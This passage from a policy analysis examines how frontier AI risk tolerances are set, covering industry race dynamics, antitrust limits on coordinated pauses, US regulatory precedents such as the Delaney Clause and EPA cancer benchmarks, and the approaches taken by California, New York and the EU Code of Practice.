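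Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but doesn't prevent accidents during development. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out.

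The United States and China could do most to impose a common pace, but neither government welcomed the idea. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

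At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold. It also lists four Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", the commentary reports, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The race models predict the most corner-cutting when competitors are this close.

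These events contradict the simplest version of the thesis, that every company becomes as reckless as the most reckless one. OpenAI paused after its own failure, and Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident had forced it to. Google's releases don't prove that it was less careful, since a company can release models quickly and still test them well. But Anthropic's delay reduced only the risk from its own models, and the public was still exposed to whatever risk the other companies chose to take.

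### Reputation, customers and liability

Amodei thinks market forces can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls the process a "race to the top". He also argues that carefully built AI can help defend against AI that others build carelessly. If so, a cautious developer could reduce the total risk by more than its own share.

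Reputation works best on practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can find out whether a company admits evaluators, but not whether its yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Companies can also fall short of promises they make publicly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators. But he concludes that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

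Customers have even less reason to enforce caution about catastrophes. A bank that buys an AI model will care whether it leaks account details, because the bank would suffer from the leak. But the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic that somebody else started with the same model. A race to the top also won't make much difference unless the least cautious developer joins it. In the example of the five developers, perfect safety at the four most cautious would remove only a tenth of the risk.

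The threat of lawsuits affects even companies that care little about their reputation. Williams and colleagues argue that it could also discourage developers from copying a rival's weaker safeguards, since a company that once guarded against a danger can hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. But the deterrent is limited because owners can't lose more than their company is worth. Amodei wants to preserve liability but doesn't think it's enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees.

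### Antitrust limits on agreeing to slow down

If no company can slow the race alone, competitors could agree on a common pace, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output.

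Stronger commitments carry more legal risk. A company that pauses on its own raises little concern because it has made no agreement. Felstead thinks a direct agreement between companies is less defensible than separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. But under those contracts, one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. A formal pact carries the most risk. Verification, notification and penalties for cheating would make it effective, but they would also help a court establish that an agreement exists.

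A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety, the Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by dangerous test results, because AI catastrophes would mostly harm people who never dealt with the companies. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

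There are good reasons for antitrust scrutiny here. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that benefits Anthropic, since established companies can afford regulatory burdens that would ruin newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning it. Felstead wants to make safety agreements easier but opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. He wants guidance from the antitrust agencies on when a safety pause could be lawful.

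A voluntary agreement that needs every company's consent gives each one a veto. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse then works in reverse. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile agreement, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41 per cent. The others could go ahead without the company that refused, but the agreement would not bind the company whose restraint might matter most.

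A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability threshold would avoid both problems. The companies would be obeying a law instead of conspiring, as Felstead points out, and none could refuse to join. But an American statute would not by itself bind a Chinese developer. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

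## Legislatures or agencies: how much of the level a statute should fix

A statute can bind every frontier developer in a country, which no company's policy can do. Its drafters have to decide how much of the risk tolerance to write into the text. They can delegate the rest to an agency, within limits the statute sets.

Legislators have roughly four options. They can ban a hazard, such as any AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They can set a numerical limit, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. They can choose a verbal standard such as "unreasonable risk" and let others interpret it. Or they can give an agency power to act with hardly any instruction about the level. "Adequate protection", the American standard for nuclear power, comes close to this last option.

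In 1934 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to regulate broadcasting in the public interest, and the statute still says little about what that requires. In 1949 the commissioners used that power to require fair coverage of controversial issues. In 1987 Congress voted to put the requirement into a statute, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. That summer a new set of commissioners abolished the requirement, although the law had not changed.

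### A flat ban on carcinogens

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe before selling them. Congressman James Delaney secured a clause under which no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that an additive caused cancer, the agency could not choose a permitted level because the statute had set it at zero.

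The ban was easier to apply when chemists measured residues in parts per million and knew of few carcinogens. Later instruments could detect parts per billion or less, and animal tests at high doses identified many more carcinogens. The ban therefore applied to more substances each decade without another vote in Congress.

A flat ban on dangerous AI models would have the same problem. Suppose a statute banned any model that helped a tester with a biological weapon, and one model's safeguards failed in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. A tester who made 300 attempts would have a 3 per cent chance of seeing a failure, while one who made 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. The model would probably be legal under the first test and illegal under the second. A flat ban works better for conduct that is either present or absent, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons.

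The Delaney Clause also came under political pressure. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress suspended the ban within the year and kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused the tumours through a mechanism that doesn't occur in people.

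In the 1980s the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, because it considered their cancer risks trivial. It estimated the lifetime risks at no more than 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA. Courts often presume that legislators don't mean to regulate trivial matters, but this court refused to because the statute's wording was almost absolute and Congress had kept it in 1960 after hearing arguments for giving the agency more discretion.

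The clause also covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food. Raw crops had a looser standard, so a residue could be legal in a tomato but illegal in ketchup. In 1987 a National Research Council panel pointed out that the clause could make food more dangerous, since it blocked new pesticides with tiny cancer risks and left older, riskier ones in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt negligible risks in 1988, but another appeals court rejected the exemption in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

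In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". A House committee said it expected this to mean a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in a million. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye caused cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

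### How agencies turned words into numbers

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, that could mean requiring zero emissions and closing whole industries. The EPA mostly avoided the choice, setting limits for only seven pollutants in twenty years.

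In 1989, after a court ruling on vinyl chloride, the EPA put numbers on the phrase in its rules for benzene. It presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the person most exposed. It would then consider costs in trying to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Spread over 70 years, these levels come to about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 70 million a year.

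In 1990 Congress wrote a cancer risk threshold into the Clean Air Act. It listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to begin with limits based on what the cleanest plants already achieved. If those limits left the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the EPA had to issue further standards. But Congress also preserved the EPA's approach from 1989, and a federal appeals court held in 2008 that the further standards did not have to bring the risk below 1 in a million. The EPA can therefore still accept a risk a hundred times higher, so legislators who want a number to be a limit have to say so in the statute.

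The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used the phrase "unreasonable risk", which American AI bills later adopted. Congress didn't define it, but a House report described weighing the harm a chemical might do against the benefits society would lose through regulation. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. An appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that it chose the least burdensome option. The judges also objected to the cost, which for asbestos pipe was $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The EPA didn't ban another existing chemical under the Act for decades.

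In 2016 Congress kept the phrase "unreasonable risk" but made it stand for a very different tolerance. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which matter only when it chooses a remedy. For lifetime cancer risk, it generally uses benchmarks from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 (the figure for workers), but it doesn't treat them as strict limits.

An AI agency could not safely adopt these benchmarks. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people somewhere in the world. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people, so each person's risk of being killed over a 70-year period would be about 1 in 114,000. The model would fall well within the EPA's 1 in 10,000 limit because that limit, like the NRC's safety goals, does not account for how many people might die at once.

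### The case for legislatures

Setting a tolerance is a value judgement, and legislators have the clearest mandate to make it. David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had sued the EPA over lead in petrol, argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that delegating the decision to agencies lets legislators avoid it. They can take credit for promising clean air and then blame the agency for the cost. If they had to vote on a number, voters would know whom to hold responsible.

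Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, defended delegation in a 1985 article, *Prodelegation*. He pointed out that voters also elect a president, who directs the agencies, and that a vague statute lets policy follow the result of that election. This argument works well for ordinary regulation but is less reassuring for catastrophic AI risk, because a new president could loosen the tolerance for a danger that most voters will not see until it is too late.

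A number in a statute is also more visible than one in an agency's guidance. The EPA's 1 in 10,000 figure has shaped decisions about industrial pollution for over thirty years, but few people outside the field know of it. On the other hand, agencies usually have to publish proposals, answer comments and defend their reasoning in court, while legislators can pick a figure without explaining it.

Statutes are also hard to change, which protects a tolerance from lobbying and from a change of administration. The Delaney Clause outlasted repeated attempts by two agencies to soften it, but its durability also kept its mistakes in force for pesticides for 38 years. Technical provisions about AI can go out of date much faster. The New York and California laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods each year halved the computing power needed for a given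 dangerous ability, a developer could after four years produce a model with that ability using a sixteenth as many operations, and the laws would not cover it.

### The case for agencies

Agencies can employ specialists and revise their rules as they learn. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, calls for standards that regulators can update rapidly, backed by a supervisory authority or licences. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that statute require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and that agencies have the power to set and enforce more detailed standards.

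The argument from expertise depends on the agency having expertise, but Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They therefore recommend that policymakers begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as regulators learn. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated or encourage companies to tick boxes. The proposal relies on developers being able to cope with uncertainty about what the principles require.

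Agencies don't always revise quickly either. The EPA spent ten years on its asbestos ban, and a court struck down most of it two years later. An AI agency that slow would be writing rules for models that developers had long since stopped using.

An agency that handles many hazards can also treat them more consistently than a legislature that responds to one scare at a time. In 1987, Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens, made under statutes with very different wording. Regulators had acted against nearly every chemical with a lifetime risk above about 4 in 1,000 and almost none below 1 in a million. Between those levels, cost mattered most. That range is wide, but the pattern suggests that officials converged on rough limits that Congress had never enacted.

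For AI, these arguments suggest that a legislature could fix the tolerance while an agency kept the tests up to date. A risk threshold can outlast several generations of models, so the legislature could revisit it every few years.

### What American doctrine permits

If Congress prohibited developers from deploying any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe and told an agency to write the rules, opponents could argue that Congress had given away its power to legislate. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving an agency or the president too little guidance.

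In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the EPA's power to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court had objected that the EPA had no criterion for choosing one level over another. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had never required a statute to supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much.

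*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed this permissive approach by six votes to three. The case concerned charges that telephone companies pay to fund service in poor and rural areas. The challengers wanted a numerical cap on the total, but the majority thought Congress had done enough by making clear what policy the FCC should pursue and where its authority ended. An AI statute that defined the catastrophes it covered would probably pass this test, even if it didn't specify a probability. The three dissenters would have required more of Congress, so a later Court could be stricter.

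The same ruling matters for statutes that rely on verification organisations. A private company calculates how much money the telephone programme needs, and the challengers called this an unlawful delegation to a private body. The majority disagreed because the FCC kept the final decision. A private AI tester could probably advise a federal agency on whether a model met the tolerance, but a statute that let the tester decide alone would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

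Under the major questions doctrine, which the US Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The EPA had relied on an old and rarely used provision to push electricity generation away from coal. An AI agency that relied on the words "unreasonable risk" to halt all frontier training would invite the same objection. Congress could largely prevent it by stating that the agency may set a maximum probability of catastrophe and forbid training or deployment above it. An agency that claimed this power under an older law on chemicals or consumer products would have a much weaker case.

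In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and required judges to find the best reading themselves. But it recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, for example by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, judges decide the limits of the discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

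Under the hypothetical AI statute, a court would therefore probably decide whether a model's benefits can make a risk reasonable, because that depends on what the word means. The agency could then choose between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, if the statute had clearly left that choice to it. If benefits count, the agency might approve a risky model that speeds up cancer research, while under the 2016 approach to chemicals it would have to call the same risk unreasonable. Congress can settle whether benefits count in one sentence, as it did for chemicals.

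### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first major American bill with such a standard in August 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

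The bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent such risks. Legislators had softened this from "reasonable assurance" after criticism from companies including Anthropic. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety measures with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This comparison was only one factor, but it would have given developers a partial defence if safeguards were weak across the industry.

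The bill would have let a state agency and a new board update which models it covered, set auditing rules and issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. It did not assign anyone to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. In practice, the attorney general would have decided which risks to challenge, and judges would have decided which were unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but didn't reject the idea of a legal standard for catastrophic risk. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that "adaptability is critical" for such a young technology, which is an objection to fixing the scope by training cost and computing power. The bill had partly met that objection by letting the state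 revise the computing threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same standard. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included much of a company's own use of a model, apart from training and testing.

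The legislature therefore fixed the severity of the harm but not its probability, and it gave no agency the power to set one. Schuett and colleagues had recommended combining broad principles with close supervision, but New York's bill contained a broad principle and no regulator to develop it. The attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court for an injunction. Judges would have had to decide case by case how much risk was unreasonable.

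The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban under the heading "strict liability". The label partly fits, because a careful developer could still have broken the rule if its model turned out to be too dangerous. But the word "unreasonable" would have let the developer argue that the model's benefits justified the risk.

The bill's definition of harm might also have weakened the ban considerably. Harm caused by a terrorist using a model counted only if the terrorist's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A court that took "probable" to mean more likely than not could have excused a developer whose model created a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that killed thousands.

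Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she first proposed a text almost identical to California's SB 53, the weaker law that followed the veto, and that legislators then won back some additions. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

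The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, repealed and replaced the whole article that contained the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the replacement has no such ban.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Version taking effect on 1 January 2027 |
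|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployment | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None based on the level of risk |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Who sets the thresholds | Courts, by interpreting "unreasonable" | Each large developer, in its published framework |
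| Agency's power to make rules | None | Rules to implement the law, including further reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on this scale and drops the "probable consequence" wording, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. It therefore covers more kinds of harm than the original did. But the definition only determines what developers must assess and report, so a developer that finds a material risk of mass deaths can still release the model if its own framework allows it.

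The office that will carry out the law, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, could hardly restore the ban by regulation. Federal delegation doctrine doesn't bind state agencies acting under state law, but New York has its own version. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had weighed health against economic interests without guidance from the legislature. If the office set a maximum probability of catastrophe, it would be making a similar choice, and doing so after the legislature had deleted the ban.

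A stricter level would therefore need another statute. World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* reports that at a press conference in September 2026, Hochul did not directly answer whether she regretted the changes, but said the legislature could strengthen the law in its next session. Andrew Gounardes, the Act's sponsor in the state Senate, had a bill in committee that would have the state set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a further proposal from November, called RAISE Act 2.0, with daily fines and yearly outside audits. Higher fines would make developers take their own frameworks more seriously, whereas minimum standards would let the state decide part of what those frameworks must contain.

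The federal government could also resist any such law. President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the White House has urged Congress to override them. If Congress did so without setting its own tolerance, the decision would stay with developers.

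## Laws that leave the level to developers and supervise it

New York's amended law is one of several that require large developers to set and publish a tolerance and keep to it, without specifying how strict it must be. Legislators then don't have to pick a number for a technology that is hard to assess, but they can still make a company explain its criteria to a public authority and penalise it for breaking them. The European Union has the most detailed arrangement of this kind.

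### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". These are large-scale risks to public health, safety or society that arise from the models' most advanced abilities. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

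In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that developers can follow to show they have met their duties under the EU AI Act. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral supported the code, while Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

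Commitment 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with catastrophic risk, requires each developer to adopt a safety framework. The framework must contain the developer's criteria for accepting risk and its reasons for choosing them. The developer must also describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, but it could report that they have no influence and still comply.

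Under Commitment 4, the developer sets "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. It needs them for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. The developer must explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin in case its tests miss an ability or its safeguards fail.

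The code leaves the meaning of "acceptable" to the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, starts one tier at the point where a model can succeed half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the template's tiers. Another developer could choose 40 hours in a framework that otherwise read much the same, and its models could then become far better at hacking before stricter safeguards applied.

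Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by the risk researcher Henry Papadatos, calls this a major advance on companies' earlier practice. But under the code, developers can give estimates in words such as "unlikely", which one company could use for a 1 in 100 chance and another for 1 in 100,000.

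The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its criteria. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Commitment 7 then requires the developer to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation invalid, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends its main reasons without delay. The Office can therefore object to a release, but the developer doesn't need its approval. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or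 reduce the risk.

### What the AI Office can do about a loose tolerance

If a developer reported that it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help somebody kill thousands of people, the AI Office could reply that the developer hasn't followed the code. The code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. Under that definition, a criterion much looser than those of competitors would be hard to defend, but the AI Office's argument is weaker if every company is lax.

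Under the code, risks that companies took before it existed can also become a baseline, although no public authority ever approved them. A model that was already on the market can count as a "safe reference model" if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that is similarly safe is exempt from some requirements, such as giving outside evaluators free access.

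The Office can also rely on the Act itself, which since 2 August 2026 has allowed the Commission to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can request further safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict the model. It can also negotiate with the developer and make the safeguards the developer offers legally binding.

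The Act gives officials no numerical tolerance, so they have to apply their own when deciding whether a concern is serious enough. The developer sets its tolerance first, but the Commission could overrule one it considers far too loose.

No public decision appears to show the Commission doing so. That is weak evidence of leniency, since its powers were only a few months old in December 2026 and it may have pressed companies in private. But other developers and the public can't learn from private pressure how much risk the Commission will accept.

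The Commission may also lack the staff to challenge a developer's reasoning. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They found the existing staff exceptional but few, with nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, but AI Frontiers doubts that fines will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

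### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

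As in New York, the definition determines only what a developer must assess. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing its own thresholds and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

A law that holds developers to their own promises rewards vague ones. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model whose safeguards fail against more than 1 per cent of attackers, then releases one that fails against 2 per cent. The state can sue it. A second company promises only "appropriate" safeguards and releases a model that fails against 20 per cent. The second company has exposed the public to more danger, but the state would find it much harder to prove a violation.

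SB 53 is stronger than the EU's rules in one respect, because developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The AI Act doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, according to AI Frontiers, which considers this a crucial gap for loss of control.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An outside auditor could find that the first company had broken its 1 per cent promise, which the attorney general might otherwise never learn. But if auditors measure each company against its own framework, the second company would probably pass.

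### Whether a commitment made in advance binds a developer

CSET concedes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk under the EU code, but argues that setting criteria beforehand ensures they "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". AI Frontiers makes a similar case for deciding which abilities are unacceptable before a model is ready for release.

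The argument works only if amending the criteria is harder than meeting them. The code requires a developer to adopt its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but sets no explicit waiting period for later amendments. The developer must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. California's SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. A developer in California could therefore discover that a model had crossed a threshold, raise the threshold and release the model within a week, then explain the change several weeks later.

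Companies have revisited their criteria around the time the criteria began to matter, as Anthropic did with automated research and OpenAI did with Astra. Neither case proves that a company broke a legal commitment; Anthropic, for example, publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53. But both cases show that pressure to change a threshold is most likely when the threshold would restrain the developer.

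Advance commitment still does some good. Outsiders would not have known that Anthropic had removed a threshold if the company had not published it, and a company that has to explain such a change may decide that a small commercial advantage isn't worth the criticism. But criticism alone is unlikely to stop a company if a three-month delay would cost it $500 million, so the commitment is weakest when the company has most to gain from breaking it.

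A legislature could make these commitments firmer without setting the level itself. It could let companies tighten their criteria immediately but make them wait six months before a looser criterion took effect, unless the regulator agreed to an earlier date. The exception would matter if a badly designed threshold blocked a harmless model. The regulator would then have to judge whether the developer was correcting a mistake or accepting more risk.

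### California's verification organisations

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a sponsor, argued that the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

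Her bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting any audit covered by the law in California. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, each audit report must state whether the company kept to its internal safety standards.

The companion law, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognise auditors as independent verification organisations. Auditors must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

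A verification organisation can go beyond checking compliance and estimate how dangerous a model is, but the law doesn't let it decide whether that danger is acceptable. The two laws cover audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and under SB 53 the company still chooses its own thresholds. If an auditor estimated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the developer could release the model anyway.

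Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given private bodies much more authority. To certify models, a body would have had to show the attorney general a plan for "acceptable mitigation of risk", and it could have withdrawn certificates from models that failed its requirements. At first, certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, and then removed it. A later version still included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not.

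Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved their main deadlines forward. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and set up the register by December 2027. The order also directs the agency to study whether to place verifiers inside developers' laboratories and whether to require independent checks of developers' frameworks and risk assessments. Those checks would follow "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". If legislators enacted that wording, a private organisation could set much of the tolerance.

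### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a clearer division of work, in which governments set the outcomes that regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, test for compliance and compete to find cheaper or more effective methods. Government would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short.

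Under this scheme, elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to stay within that limit. Private regulators might also be able to afford technical staff whom governments struggle to recruit. But they might compete by being lenient, since companies would prefer an undemanding regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, so the scheme depends on whether officials can tell good regulators from bad ones.

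A government can judge a private regulator by its results where accidents are common enough to count. American human drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 24 per 2 billion miles. If self-driving cars overseen by a private regulator covered 2 billion miles in a year and caused 50 deaths, that would be a clear warning.

Catastrophes from AI would be too rare to serve as a warning, so officials would have to measure something more frequent, such as how often safeguards fail in staged attacks. They would need a risk model to choose the permitted failure rate. Government would therefore still need much of the expertise that the scheme is supposed to let it hire from outside.

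SB 813 borrows the idea of recognised private experts, but it doesn't require developers to use them or have government set the outcome they must achieve. California could move closer to the full scheme. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations that followed Newsom's order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

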